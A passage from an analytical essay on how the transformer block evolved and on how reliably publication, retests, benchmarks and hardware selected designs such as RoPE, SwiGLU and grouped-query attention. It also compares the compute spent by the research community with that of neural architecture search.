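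SwiGLU, part of the standard "human-designed" block, also came partly from an automated search. Shazeer took its activation function, Swish, from a 2017 paper by Ramachandran, Zoph and Le, *Searching for activation functions*, which used software to search for such functions.

### Rotary position encoding

Attention by itself ignores word order, so the network needs that information from elsewhere. Vaswani and colleagues added sine waves of different wavelengths to the input. They hoped this would make it easy to attend by relative position, since the encoding of a position a fixed distance away is a linear function of the current position's encoding. They preferred sine waves to learned encodings because sine waves might extend to longer texts than the model had seen in training.

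Jianlin Su derived rotary embedding, or RoPE, in a series of blog posts in early 2021. The requirement, as EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, explains it, was that the attention score between two words should depend on how far apart they are and not on where they are in the text. For words at positions $m$ and $n$, with vectors $x_m$ and $x_n$, this means finding functions $f_q$ and $f_k$ such that

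$$f_q(x_m,m)^{T}f_k(x_n,n)=g(x_m,x_n,m-n)$$

Rotation is a solution. Take a query $q$ and a key $k$ of two numbers each, and turn them through angles proportional to their positions. If $R_{\alpha}$ is a rotation by the angle $\alpha$, then

$$(R_{m\theta}\,q)^{T}(R_{n\theta}\,k)=q^{T}R_{(n-m)\theta}\,k$$

so only the distance $n-m$ remains. A real head splits its query and key into many such pairs and gives each pair its own angle $\theta$.

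The derivation guarantees that scores depend on relative position, but other researchers had to test whether this makes a better language model. RoPE first attracted interest among Chinese language researchers. In April 2021, EleutherAI published *rotary embeddings* to bring it to a wider audience, reporting that RoPE matched or beat every other available method across many setups. Two large models from 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B and PaLM, use RoPE, according to interdb.jp's *17.2. Positional Encoding*. The Llama models also use it.

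Even a derived design contains choices that nobody derived. The constant 10,000 set the wavelengths of the 2017 sine waves, and RoPE commonly uses it to set its angles. The models in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) keep 10,000 in layers that attend only to nearby text. In layers that attend to all the text, they use 100 and rotate only part of each head. Google's Gemma 4 also rotates only part of each head in such layers. Pythia, a set of models from 2023, had already applied RoPE to just a quarter of each head, according to *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026).

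### Shared keys and values

When a language model writes, it produces one word fragment at a time, and for each it has to reload the keys and values of all the text so far. Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, worked out how much memory traffic this causes per arithmetic operation. The ratio is of order

$$\frac{n}{d}+\frac{1}{b}$$

where $n$ is the length of the text, $d$ the width of the vectors and $b$ the number of texts the model processes at once. Larger batches reduce the second term. To reduce the first, Shazeer let all $h$ heads share a single set of keys and values while keeping their own queries, which divides $n/d$ by $h$. He called this multi-query attention.

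Shazeer could predict the gain in speed from arithmetic, but not how sharing would affect quality. He therefore compared multi-query attention with simpler ways of shrinking the keys and values, such as using fewer or smaller heads, and widened the feed-forward layers so that every model had 211 million parameters. The original model scored 26.7 BLEU on the development data, multi-query attention 26.5, and the best of the simpler alternatives 26.2. Multi-query attention cut the decoder's time per word fragment from 46 microseconds to 3.8.

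*GQA* (2023) introduced grouped-query attention, a compromise in which several heads share keys and values but the model keeps more than one set. Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter model, from the same year, still had separate keys and values for each head. Mistral 7B, Qwen2 7B and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model use grouped-query attention.

The change to attention is the least settled of those in the block. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 59 model releases from 2022 to September 2026 and finds that designs are diversifying. None of the 6 classifiable releases from 2022 and 2023 mixed different attention or memory mechanisms in one model, but 9 of 25 did in 2024 and 2025, and 17 of 27 did in 2026. Only one of 11 leading open-weight models used plain grouped-query attention throughout. The Chinese company MiniMax switched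 from a mixed design to full grouped-query attention, then to another mixed design. Tan and colleagues chose the releases by hand, so the proportions are rough, but labs are clearly still trying alternatives.

### How much the proposers knew

None of these changes looks like a random mutation. Su derived RoPE from the requirement that attention scores depend on relative position, and Shazeer designed multi-query attention to reduce memory traffic during decoding. Zhang and Sennrich had a hypothesis about which half of LayerNorm mattered. The gated activations are the closest to random variation, but even there Shazeer was recombining parts that had worked elsewhere.

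The number of alternatives a proposer tested together roughly indicates how much they knew. Shazeer had one main candidate for attention, which he chose on the basis of arithmetic. He tried five kinds of gate, which makes sense if he couldn't predict which would work best. Campbell's preferred word, "unjustified", describes that choice better than "blind" does. In every case, knowledge only narrowed the options, and someone still had to train models to find out whether the change was worthwhile.

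This may not generalise far, because these are the proposals that survived, and the ones that failed may have had equally good reasons behind them. Authors also write up their reasons after seeing the results, as Gencoglu and colleagues complained. Nor were the inventors a random sample of thousands of researchers. One of them, Shazeer, proposed multi-head attention, multi-query attention and SwiGLU. In a community search, a few people could well propose most of the important variants while many others test and spread them.

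A study of a much larger population also suggests that changes have a direction. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and adapt each other's. If adaptations changed traits at random, a model should resemble its parent more than its sibling, another adaptation of the same parent, because twice as many changes separate siblings. Instead, siblings were more alike, which suggests that developers tend to make the same changes. But the study compared descriptions of the models, including licences, languages and tasks, and a tendency to switch to English or to a permissive licence doesn't tell us how people think of new architectures.

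### Ablations as a measure of guidance

Spiro tried to measure the guidance directly, using 935 ablation experiments from 161 papers. For each one, Spiro calculated the relative change in performance:

$$\Delta=\frac{\text{ablated}-\text{baseline}}{|\text{baseline}|}$$

The key figure is the 13% of the 568 component removals that helped, against 1 to 6% of mutations in organisms.

Spiro's interpretation uses a fitness landscape, a map on which each possible design's height represents how well it works. For both viruses and neural networks, most steps from a good design lead downhill, and a few lead a long way down. This would explain why the effects of changes have a similar distribution in both, with a long tail of severe damage. On this reading, the landscape determines the shape of the distribution, and the additional helpful changes measure the value of guidance.

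Researchers usually run an ablation to show that a component of a finished model was worth including, not to improve the model, so they expect the score to fall when they remove it. If they were good at choosing components and checked them thoroughly, removal should very rarely help. A share of 13% could just as well mean that many published models contain parts they would be better off without, or parts that help on some other measure. Better guidance might lower this share, but Spiro's argument requires the opposite.

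The argument depends on the success rate of new proposals, including abandoned ones, which can't be determined from published ablations. The closest evidence comes from controlled retests such as the one by Fedus and colleagues, who found that most of the transformer changes they tested made no meaningful improvement, even though those changes had been good enough to publish.

The 13% is also doubtful as a measurement, because none of the 140 hand-curated changes helped, compared with 15.3% of those that a language model extracted. The hand-curated changes were all removals, while the extracted set also included substitutions. Spiro attributes the gap to this difference and considers the extracted set less biased. But the gap remains among removals alone. Since no hand-curated removal helped, all of the roughly 74 helpful removals must be among the 428 that the language model extracted, a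 rate of about 17%. That difference is far too large to be chance. One possible explanation is that the hand-curated changes came from landmark papers, whose components may really have been more useful. Another is that the extraction introduced errors. For measures such as perplexity, where lower is better, a higher score means the change did harm, so the sign of $\Delta$ has to be flipped, and Spiro's methods section doesn't mention doing this.

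The biological side of the comparison is weaker still. Spiro had measurements of individual mutations for only two of the eight organisms, a virus and the bacterium *E. coli*, and the *E. coli* data covered one gene. Spiro generated artificial data for the other six from published summary statistics. The curves that closely match the shape of those for fruit flies and yeast are therefore being compared with reconstructions, after both sides were rescaled to the same mean and spread. The closest organism also depends on the measure, because viruses match best on the proportions of harmful, neutral and helpful changes. The virus data cover changes to single letters of the genome, which Spiro elsewhere likens to small adjustments of a network's settings rather than to the removal of a component.

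Spiro acknowledges that the reconstruction is a limitation and raises a more basic doubt. Removing random parts from a Boeing 737 would probably give a similar curve, with mostly harmful effects and a few disastrous ones. Tests that deliberately introduce faults into software do show this pattern. The shape may reflect how complicated machines with many parts behave more than how anyone came to design them. The history of the transformer block is a small and selective sample, but it is better evidence than the ablation statistics that researchers guess intelligently.

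### Independent reinvention

Spiro also lists 14 traits that different groups invented independently three or more times. Attention, normalisation, gating and position encoding were each invented five times. Researchers may keep arriving at the same designs because only a few good ones are within reach, as the landscape interpretation predicts.

Independent invention is hard to establish in a field where everyone reads the same papers, and Spiro calls the counts upper bounds. Normalisation still has four origins under a stricter rule that requires different applications and no shared authors. But in Zhang and Sennrich's account, batch normalisation came first and worked poorly on sentences of varying length, and researchers then developed alternatives, including LayerNorm. That history is closer to descent with modification than to repeated invention. The count also depends on how broadly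 one defines a trait, and "normalisation" is very broad.

The history of the block includes a cleaner case of independent discovery. Xiong and colleagues found that models with the newer order of normalisation could train without a warm-up, and Nguyen and Salazar found the same thing independently at about the same time. Both groups were working on the same architecture and trying to solve the same problem. Cases like this strongly suggest that the discovery didn't depend on one exceptional person, and that someone else would probably have made it soon afterwards. They are weak evidence that the design is the best available, because people who improve the same starting design step by step often reach the same local optimum. They also don't settle whether the variation was blind, because random trials would keep finding the same answer if only a few answers worked.

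It can be hard to tell whether a lab reinvented an idea or copied it. Tan and colleagues list three recent models that combine recurrent layers, which compress earlier text into a fixed-size summary, with layers that can look up individual words. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 both have three recurrent layers for each lookup layer, and GLM-5.3-Flash, from a third Chinese lab, has nearly the same ratio, 34 to 11. GLM's recurrent layer is KDA, short for Kimi Delta Attention, so its developers evidently borrowed that part from Moonshot. They may have borrowed the ratio too, or tried several and found that three to one worked best, and nobody could tell which from the finished models.

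## How publication and adoption select designs, and how reliably

A proposed change has to be published and adopted before it becomes part of the standard transformer. To publish it, researchers usually have to show that it beats a baseline in their own experiments. For it to be adopted, other teams have to try it in their models and keep it.

Publication and adoption select for different things. Researchers who want to publish choose the baseline, the tasks and the amount of tuning, and one favourable comparison may be enough. A team building its next model has different code and data, has to absorb any slowdown, and can't use a change that makes training crash. It may also copy whatever a successful model used without running a comparison. We should therefore expect many published changes to work only in their inventors' setup. Adoption should filter out most of these, along with some good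 changes that are slow, awkward to implement or little known.

### The 2021 retest

The best check on the publication filter is to rebuild many published changes in one codebase and test them all the same way. Narang et al. did this in 2021 with more than 40 changes to the transformer. They used a model with 223 million weights, fixed the training settings, and tried to keep either the number of weights or the amount of computation roughly constant.

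Most of the reported gains disappeared. The changes that still helped were mostly small (such as a different activation or normalisation), made the model bigger or slower, or had been developed in the same software that the retest used. This last group suggests that a gain can depend on the surrounding code. Errors in rebuilding the changes are a less likely explanation for the lost gains, because Fedus and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new versions, and all six who replied said they were correct.

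One of the failures, the Evolved Transformer, was produced by an automated evolutionary search that started with the original transformer. In the retest, its error on held-out text was slightly higher than the baseline's (1.863 against 1.838), and it scored lower on summarising news articles (10.76 against 17.78), although it did better on SuperGLUE. Software that tests its candidates in only one setup can evidently, like people who do so, select designs whose gains don't carry over to other setups.

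The designs that researchers adopted match the retest's results fairly well. The held-out error was 1.838 for the baseline, 1.789 with SwiGLU, and 1.821 with RMSNorm, which also trained about 5% faster. Both are now in the standard block. But this is not independent confirmation, because Shazeer, who proposed SwiGLU, co-authored the retest, and later teams could read its results before choosing.

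Mixture of softmaxes, a more elaborate output layer, had the highest SuperGLUE score in the retest, 76.77 against the baseline's 71.66, but it trained about a third more slowly and never became standard.

### The 2026 retest

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with newer changes and larger models. They tested 19 modifications, though they report 20 because they count the unmodified baseline. They chose changes that covered the main parts of the block and had at least one published test on a model with 500 million weights or more. The baseline had 1.2 billion weights and used the now-standard RMSNorm, SwiGLU, RoPE and grouped-query attention. They trained every model on the same 23 billion word fragments with the same settings. The main score was the average accuracy, from 0 to 1, on 12 tests of language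 understanding, knowledge and reasoning.

Zhao and colleagues first measured the noise floor, which is how much results vary between training runs that differ only in their random seed. Three runs of the baseline scored 0.4820, 0.4815 and 0.4853, with a standard deviation of 0.00208. A change's z-score is its gain divided by this standard deviation.

Testing many changes creates a further problem. With 19 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 62% chance of at least one false alarm even if no change has any effect. Zhao and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so that each result has to be much more extreme to count. They then retrained some of the models with 3 billion weights. These are the main results:

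| Change | Gain at 1.2 billion | z-score | Gain at 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | +0.0093 | +4.47 | +0.0095 |
| HybridNorm | +0.0067 | +3.19 | Training failed |
| QK-Norm | +0.0053 | +2.51 | +0.0139 |
| Sandwich Norm | +0.0051 | +2.45 | +0.0099 |
| ReLU² | +0.0049 | +2.36 | +0.0093 |
| Selective Attention | +0.0045 | +2.15 | +0.0107 |
| QK-Norm + GeGLU | +0.0034 | +1.60 | +0.0169 |
| Selective + QK-Norm | +0.0023 | +1.11 | +0.0118 |
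| HyperConnections | −0.0203 | −9.79 | Training failed |
| AttnRes | −0.0611 | −29.47 | −0.0667 |
| SSMax | −0.0621 | −29.94 | Training failed |
| Sigmoid Attention | −0.1612 | −77.68 | −0.1803 |

At 1.2 billion weights, six changes had z-scores above 2, six had z-scores below −2, and seven were in between. After the correction, two gains and five losses were still significant.

One of the two was Softpick, which alters the share of attention each position gets. Zhao and colleagues' version subtracts the average share from each one and sets negative results to zero, so a position can be ignored completely. The other was HybridNorm, which normalises before attention but, like the 2017 transformer, after the feed-forward network. At 3 billion weights, training with HybridNorm broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500 with all three seeds. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the instability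 that Xiong and colleagues had found in the 2017 transformer's order of normalisation.

The results in the table are better than the title suggests, though. All seven promising changes that finished training at 3 billion weights beat the baseline at that size. The best, QK-Norm with GeGLU, had been within the noise at 1.2 billion weights, so a team that kept only the two changes that were significant there would have discarded it. The seven changes' order at 1.2 billion weights was almost useless for predicting their order at 3 billion.

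The larger gains also call for caution. Zhao and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter baseline only once, so chance variation in that run affects all seven gains. The average gain more than doubled, from 0.0050 to 0.0117, perhaps because these changes help more in larger models, or perhaps because the baseline run did unusually badly.

Some of the 19 were also unlikely to show a gain. Softmax-Cap limits extreme attention scores, which almost never occur in texts as short as those in this experiment. GeGLU tied with the baseline's SwiGLU, as it had in Shazeer's experiment six years earlier.

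### The case against a shared recipe

With few exceptions, both retests trained every variant with the same settings, or "recipe". This may penalise good changes, because researchers have spent years adjusting the usual recipe to suit the usual transformer, and a new design may need different settings, such as smaller training steps.

LayerScale may have done poorly in Zhao and colleagues' tests because of the training settings. It multiplies what each part of the block contributes by a learned factor that starts at 0.0001, so the new layers do almost nothing at first. Its inventors tuned this starting value and the training settings together. Zhao and colleagues didn't, and they suggest that the layers may have learned too slowly to catch up. They also acknowledge that the models that failed at 3 billion weights might have succeeded with other settings.

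A further limitation is that the test of HyperConnections used only a simplified version. The full version needs access to the input of each part, which the shared code didn't provide. The poor result is therefore weak evidence against the published design.

Fedus and colleagues answered the general objection well, arguing that a useful change should not need special settings, and that if settings were the main problem, at least a few of the changes should have happened to suit the ones used. They also tried tuning one design, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same block repeatedly. Only two of 25 configurations improved on the first attempt. The best reduced its early error from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the baseline's 2.182. But they tuned only one of more than 40 designs, so this result can't show that tuning would have been useless for the rest.

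Training every design with the same recipe seems a fair test of whether a team would benefit from adding a change to its existing model. It can't show which design would be best if researchers put equal effort into tuning each one. Researchers have tuned the standard transformer far more than any newer design, so a better design could perform worse simply because nobody has worked out how to train it. The community's search would then stay at a local optimum.

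### How good a useless change can look

Even a fair test will produce false winners if researchers run it often enough. Suppose that $n$ variants are exactly as good as the baseline and that each gets one training run. Their scores differ only by luck, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected lead of the best one over the baseline's true average is $\sigma E_n$, where

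$$E_n=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\;n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

Here $\varphi(x)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $x$ and $\Phi(x)$ is the chance of a result below $x$. For the best result to be $x$, one of the $n$ variants has to land there and the other $n-1$ have to land below it. With Zhao and colleagues' value of 0.00208 for $\sigma$, the leads are:

| Useless variants tried | Expected lead in standard deviations | Expected lead in average accuracy |
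|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 19 | 1.8 | 0.0038 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.0052 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.0067 |

QK-Norm's gain of 0.0053 is about what the luckiest of 100 useless variants would get, and HybridNorm's 0.0067 is about what the luckiest of 1,000 would. Chance gains are larger in ordinary papers, because researchers often compare one run of the new design with one run of their own baseline. Noise in both runs makes the standard deviation of the difference $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a single run. The luckiest of 1,000 useless variants would then appear to gain about 0.0095, slightly more than Softpick did.

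Grad student descent makes published gains hard to interpret. If a student tries 100 variants and writes up only the best one, readers can't correct for the other 99 tests because they don't know about them. The same problem can arise across a whole field even when everyone is honest. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for academic researchers, warns that even if each team uses a shared test set only once, the community uses it many times, and the best model may just happen to suit that test set.

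Still, some of the small gains in the 2026 results are probably real. If all 19 changes were useless, luck would produce about 0.3 z-scores of 2.15 or more on average, but there were six.

Confidence in these results depends on the noise estimate, which comes from only three runs. If the noise follows a bell curve, three runs with this spread are compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from about 0.001 to 0.013. The high end is unlikely, because repeated runs of QK-Norm and Softpick varied even less than the baseline's. But Zhao and colleagues calculated their z-scores as if the standard deviation were exactly 0.00208. Allowing for the uncertainty raises HybridNorm's p-value, the chance that a useless change would differ from the baseline by at least as much, to about 0.11, which wouldn't be significant even if HybridNorm were the only change tested. The paper also contradicts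 itself about whether the seeds changed the order of the training data as well as the starting weights. If they changed only the weights, the estimate leaves out the variation due to data order.

The evidence for Softpick is better. A design that won by luck should score lower when someone retrains it, but Softpick scored 0.4922 the first time and 0.4905 and 0.4931 when retrained, all above the best baseline run. Retraining the winner a couple of times takes little compute, and it can catch false winners even when nobody knows how many variants the inventor tried.

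### Why rankings often hold up

The evidence suggests that luck does not explain most wins on the main image benchmarks, even though the community has reused these benchmarks far more than statisticians would recommend. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) compares existing models on several versions of a new ImageNet test set. On one version, the 13 best models each lost between half a point and one point of accuracy, but none moved more than one place in the ranking.

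Automated searches had produced the top four of those 13, all versions of NASNet or the related design PNASNet. They were also the top four on the new images, so their lead was not limited to the old ones.

Something similar happened on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests. Competitors there see their scores on a public leaderboard, while a second test set stays hidden. According to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), the public ranking predicted the ranking on the hidden set very well, even when thousands of teams took part.

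These checks mostly concern particular trained models, but a ranking of architectures should also hold when the networks are retrained on different data. Moritz Hardt's group tested this with ImageNot, a dataset that matches ImageNet in size and number of classes but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. People carefully curated ImageNet, whereas the group chose ImageNot's images from a noisy web crawl using only the captions. Popular architectures ranked in exactly the same order on both datasets, and each one's relative improvement over earlier models also carried over, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

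In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt concludes that the main scientific product of benchmarks is model rankings, since accuracy figures don't replicate even between similar datasets. Model builders often tried architectures on the small images of CIFAR-10 and scaled up the promising ones to ImageNet. This practice, which estimates performance with little compute as Zoph and Le's software did, seems to have worked, because the rankings on the two datasets largely agree.

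The group can partly explain why. They proved that unreliable labels can still rank models correctly, even though they make accuracy figures misleading. Suppose a test consists of yes-or-no questions and 20% of the answers in its key are wrong at random. A model that is right 90% of the time will score 74%, and one that is right 80% of the time will score 68%. Both scores are too low, but the better model is still ahead. With a limited budget and unreliable annotators, it is best to collect one label for each of many examples instead of several labels for fewer. But this doesn't explain everything, and Hardt thinks the field got away with its habits "mostly by sheer luck".

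These findings are compatible with the transformer retests, because benchmarks can be reliable for choosing between generations of architectures and still be poor at choosing between recent variants of one design. The ImageNot comparison covered the main architectures of a decade, which included some large improvements. The transformer retests mostly covered small changes to one design, where the gains are close to the noise. Recht and colleagues also reused trained models, so differences between training runs couldn't affect their result.

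Hardt also doesn't expect the old stability to carry over to language models. Labs train them on different collections of web text, so one model may have seen more material similar to the test than another. He recommends training every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them. The 2026 retest avoids the problem because all its variants learned from the same text. But a team that adopts a design because a leading model uses it may be crediting the design for success that came from the model's data or size.

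### The choice of benchmark

The tasks researchers choose also affect which design wins. Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues called this the "benchmark lottery" in 2021. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) summarizes their point that even modest changes to the set of tasks can produce different winners when many models are compared.

The results of the 2021 retest show how easily this happens. Each of the four tasks had a different winner:

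| Task | Best design in the retest | Score | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | Mixture of softmaxes | 76.77 | 71.66 |
| Summarising news | ReGLU | 18.36 | 17.78 |
| Answering questions from memory | Switch Transformer | 26.19 | 23.02 |
| English–German translation | RMSNorm | 27.14 | 26.62 |

Some of these wins are within the noise, but a researcher who chose a single task could have published any of them. Other differences are too large to dismiss as noise. "Transparent attention", which adds connections between layers, was slightly better than the baseline at translation but scored only 54.31 on SuperGLUE.

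In the 2026 retest, Zhao and colleagues also trained the same baseline on a different brand of chip. The average score changed by only 0.0001, but accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, rose by 2.9 percentage points, and accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, fell by 2.1. An author who reported only BoolQ could have claimed a respectable improvement without changing the architecture.

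Combining results from many tasks reduces this noise, but the method of combining them can affect the ranking. Hardt compares a benchmark with many tasks to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. With some methods, adding a weak model can change the order of the strongest ones. He says the more varied the tasks, the more sensitive the overall ranking is to such irrelevant changes. With a plain average of accuracies, like the one in the 2026 retest, adding a model can't reorder the others, but the ranking still depends on which tasks the designers included.

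It takes less work to skip the tasks and measure only how well a model predicts text. In the 2021 retest, this was a good guide to SuperGLUE scores, with a rank correlation of 0.87, and a weaker guide to answering questions from memory, at 0.69. It was a much worse guide for Sigmoid Attention, which doesn't force the attention shares to add up to one. Zhao and colleagues found that this design was only 2.4% worse than the baseline at predicting text, but its average accuracy was 16 points lower. On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 42% to almost zero.

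Their breakdown by task is inconsistent, though. They write that SSMax, another variant of attention, lost between 1.4 and 2.5 points on nearly every task and had no single large drop, but those losses can't average 6.2 points, as reported. The warning about predicting text is plausible, but other researchers should check how large the effect is.

### The hardware lottery

Researchers also favour designs that run well on the machines they have. Sara Hooker named this the "hardware lottery" in a 2020 essay, which argues that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Her best-known example is neural networks, which were a minority interest for decades and flourished once researchers could run them on graphics chips developed for video games.

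Product key memory, one of the designs in the 2021 retest, is a small-scale example. It gives the network a large table of stored values and looks up only a few at a time. It predicted text better than the baseline, with an error of 1.798 against 1.838, but completed only 0.25 training steps per second, against the baseline's 3.50. In principle it needs only slightly more arithmetic than the baseline. Fedus and colleagues attribute the slowdown to an inefficient implementation in their software, which increased the number of operations about 35-fold. A team using that software would have had good reason to drop the design, regardless of its merits.

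Preferring fast designs isn't always a mistake. Users want speed, and a design that completes more training steps on the same budget may end up better even if it learns slightly less from each one. The bias comes in when people conclude that a design is the best architecture because it works best on current chips with current software.

The advantage can also grow over time. Programmers write fast code for the designs that people already use, as they did with FlashAttention, and chip makers have a strong incentive to optimise for the same operations. A new design running on ordinary code then has to compete with one that has had years of engineering. Like the tuned training recipes, this makes it harder for researchers to move away from a design once most of them have adopted it.

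### More papers than anyone can check

Both filters depend on people's time, and AI has made papers much easier to produce. arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Its AI category grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, according to Avasthi (2026), a critic of arXiv's response.

Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month and three in progress at once. Rejected papers count towards the monthly limit. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), the blog post announcing the policy, calls it a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Before AI, there was a practical limit to how fast people could write papers, and moderators only had to deal with the few who far exceeded it.

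The policy followed several narrower ones. According to the journalist Gault (2026), arXiv had already stopped accepting most review articles and position papers in computer science, required new authors to get an endorsement from an existing one, and threatened one-year bans for submitting AI slop. arXiv also reported more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more cases of authors splitting one study into several papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors was taking up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time, so good papers could wait days or weeks.

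The cap didn't reduce total submissions, at least at first. They reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One possible reason is that the cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors. The blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get round it by having different members submit. Another is that most of the growth comes from people who submit only one or two papers a month, whom the cap doesn't affect.

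More papers would affect the search even if their quality stayed the same. If the number of useless variants doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, the luckiest one's expected lead over the baseline would rise only slightly, from 3.2 standard deviations to 3.4. But the number that beat the baseline by at least two standard deviations would also double, from about 23 to about 46, and each of those could become a paper that other teams would have to test or ignore.

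Avasthi objects that arXiv lets volunteers' time decide how much science enters the record each month, when AI now lets people get from a question to a result in days. The complaint is reasonable, but for architectures the more serious bottleneck comes after moderation, when other teams have to retrain models to check a design. In the 2026 retest, each run at 1.2 billion weights took one eight-chip machine about 16 hours, and each run at 3 billion took two such machines about three days. As long as checking a design takes so much more time and computing than writing a paper about it, other teams will have to choose most of what they test on some other basis, such as the reputation of the lab that proposed it.

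## What the community search cost and what it found

Zoph and Le's 2016 search for an image network used 800 graphics chips for 28 days. A year later, Vaswani and colleagues trained all the models in the transformer paper on one machine with eight chips. Judging by these two projects, people need far less computation than software does to search for architectures.

The comparison is unfair, though, because the total for the NAS run includes all 12,800 networks it tried, whereas the transformer paper covers only the experiments selected for publication. The transformer is also one of a few big successes among thousands of proposals. If the community is a search, its total should include the failed proposals, just as the NAS total includes the bad networks.

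NAS also relies on earlier human work, because its search spaces start from human designs. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues built NASNet's search space from operations common in the literature on image networks. Random sampling from this space did only slightly worse than their trained controller, which suggests that much of NASNet's quality came from choices people had made in advance.

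### The compute behind published experiments

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute behind 36 innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open-weight language models, used in pretraining (the long first stage of training, on large amounts of text). Where the original papers gave enough detail, Barnett worked out the FLOP, or arithmetic operations, needed to train each model in them and added these up. Eight of the 36 are changes to the architecture:

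| Change | Year | FLOP for the paper's experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| RMSNorm | 2019 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| SwiGLU | 2020 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ |
| RoPE | 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Grouped-query attention | 2023 | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| Longer wavelengths for RoPE | 2023 | 1.0 × 10²² |
| DeepSeekMoE (uses only some feed-forward networks for each word fragment) | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Multi-head latent attention (compresses keys and values) | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ |

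Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount needed grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). The computing power a dollar buys grew about 1.3-fold a year, so spending per innovation roughly doubled each year. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no compute. Most of these nine are ways of dividing the same calculation among many chips, and researchers can test them without training a whole model.

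All 36 add up to about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Seven of them, all from 2022 or later, account for nearly 80% of this.

Barnett warns that these figures are lower bounds on the compute researchers used. They leave out failed runs and early explorations that the papers didn't report. They also leave out the earlier research that each innovation built on, and the later work, often spread over several papers, that checked whether the innovation still helped in larger models. But the innovations could have required less compute than these figures, because researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully.

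### The NAS run in the same units

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* converts the 2016 NAS run into FLOP. It assumes that each chip, an Nvidia K40, could perform 4.2 trillion operations per second and that the search used 33% of this capacity:

$$800\times 28\times 86{,}400\times(4.2\times 10^{12})\times 0.33\approx 2.7\times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

There are 86,400 seconds in a day. As a check, OpenAI also multiplied the number of networks by the operations needed to train each one, which gave 1.9 × 10²¹. (Zoph and colleagues give the total as 22,400 GPU-hours, but 800 chips for 28 days is 22,400 GPU-days. Anyone using the printed unit would underestimate the cost 24-fold.)

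The NAS run therefore used 48 to 67 times as much compute as the experiments in the transformer paper. NAS soon needed less compute. The search for NASNet ran on 500 faster chips for four days and used about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, assuming the same 33% utilization. That is 15 times as much as the transformer experiments used.

The design people use today, however, includes several later changes to the 2017 transformer. Adding the compute used in the papers that introduced RMSNorm, SwiGLU, RoPE and grouped-query attention brings the total to 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, the same as the NAS run. The apparent advantage of human design therefore disappears even without counting unpublished experiments, though the grouped-query attention paper alone accounts for 70% of this total.

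To include the unpublished experiments, let $R$ be the 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in the transformer paper. Suppose the project really used $m$ times as much, that researchers had to complete $a$ projects of this size for each one that succeeded, and that other teams spent $v$ times $R$ on checking the winner. The full cost is then

$$C=R\,(m a+v)$$

The community search costs more than the NAS run if $ma+v$ is greater than 67, or 48 with OpenAI's lower estimate. The values in this table are only illustrations:

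| $m$: all runs ÷ reported runs | $a$: projects per success | $v$: checking by others | Total FLOP | Compared with the NAS run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1/67 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 8.0 × 10²⁰ | 0.3 |
| 5 | 10 | 17 | 2.7 × 10²¹ | 1 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 8.8 × 10²¹ | 3.3 |

The comparison would reverse if there were five times as many runs as the paper reports and only one project in ten succeeded, which would not be surprising.

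Checking can also take a lot of compute. Training takes about six FLOP per weight for each word fragment. A single run in Zhao and colleagues' 2026 retest had 1.2 billion weights and 23 billion word fragments, so it used about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, four times as much as the whole transformer paper. Training each of the retest's 20 designs once takes more compute than the 2016 NAS run, although compute was much cheaper by then.

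The answer also depends on which rival systems count as part of the same search. OpenAI's very rough estimate for Google's 2016 translation system, which used an older type of network, is 6.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. Counting that system as a losing candidate in the search that led to the transformer is enough to reverse the comparison.

### Every job behind one paper

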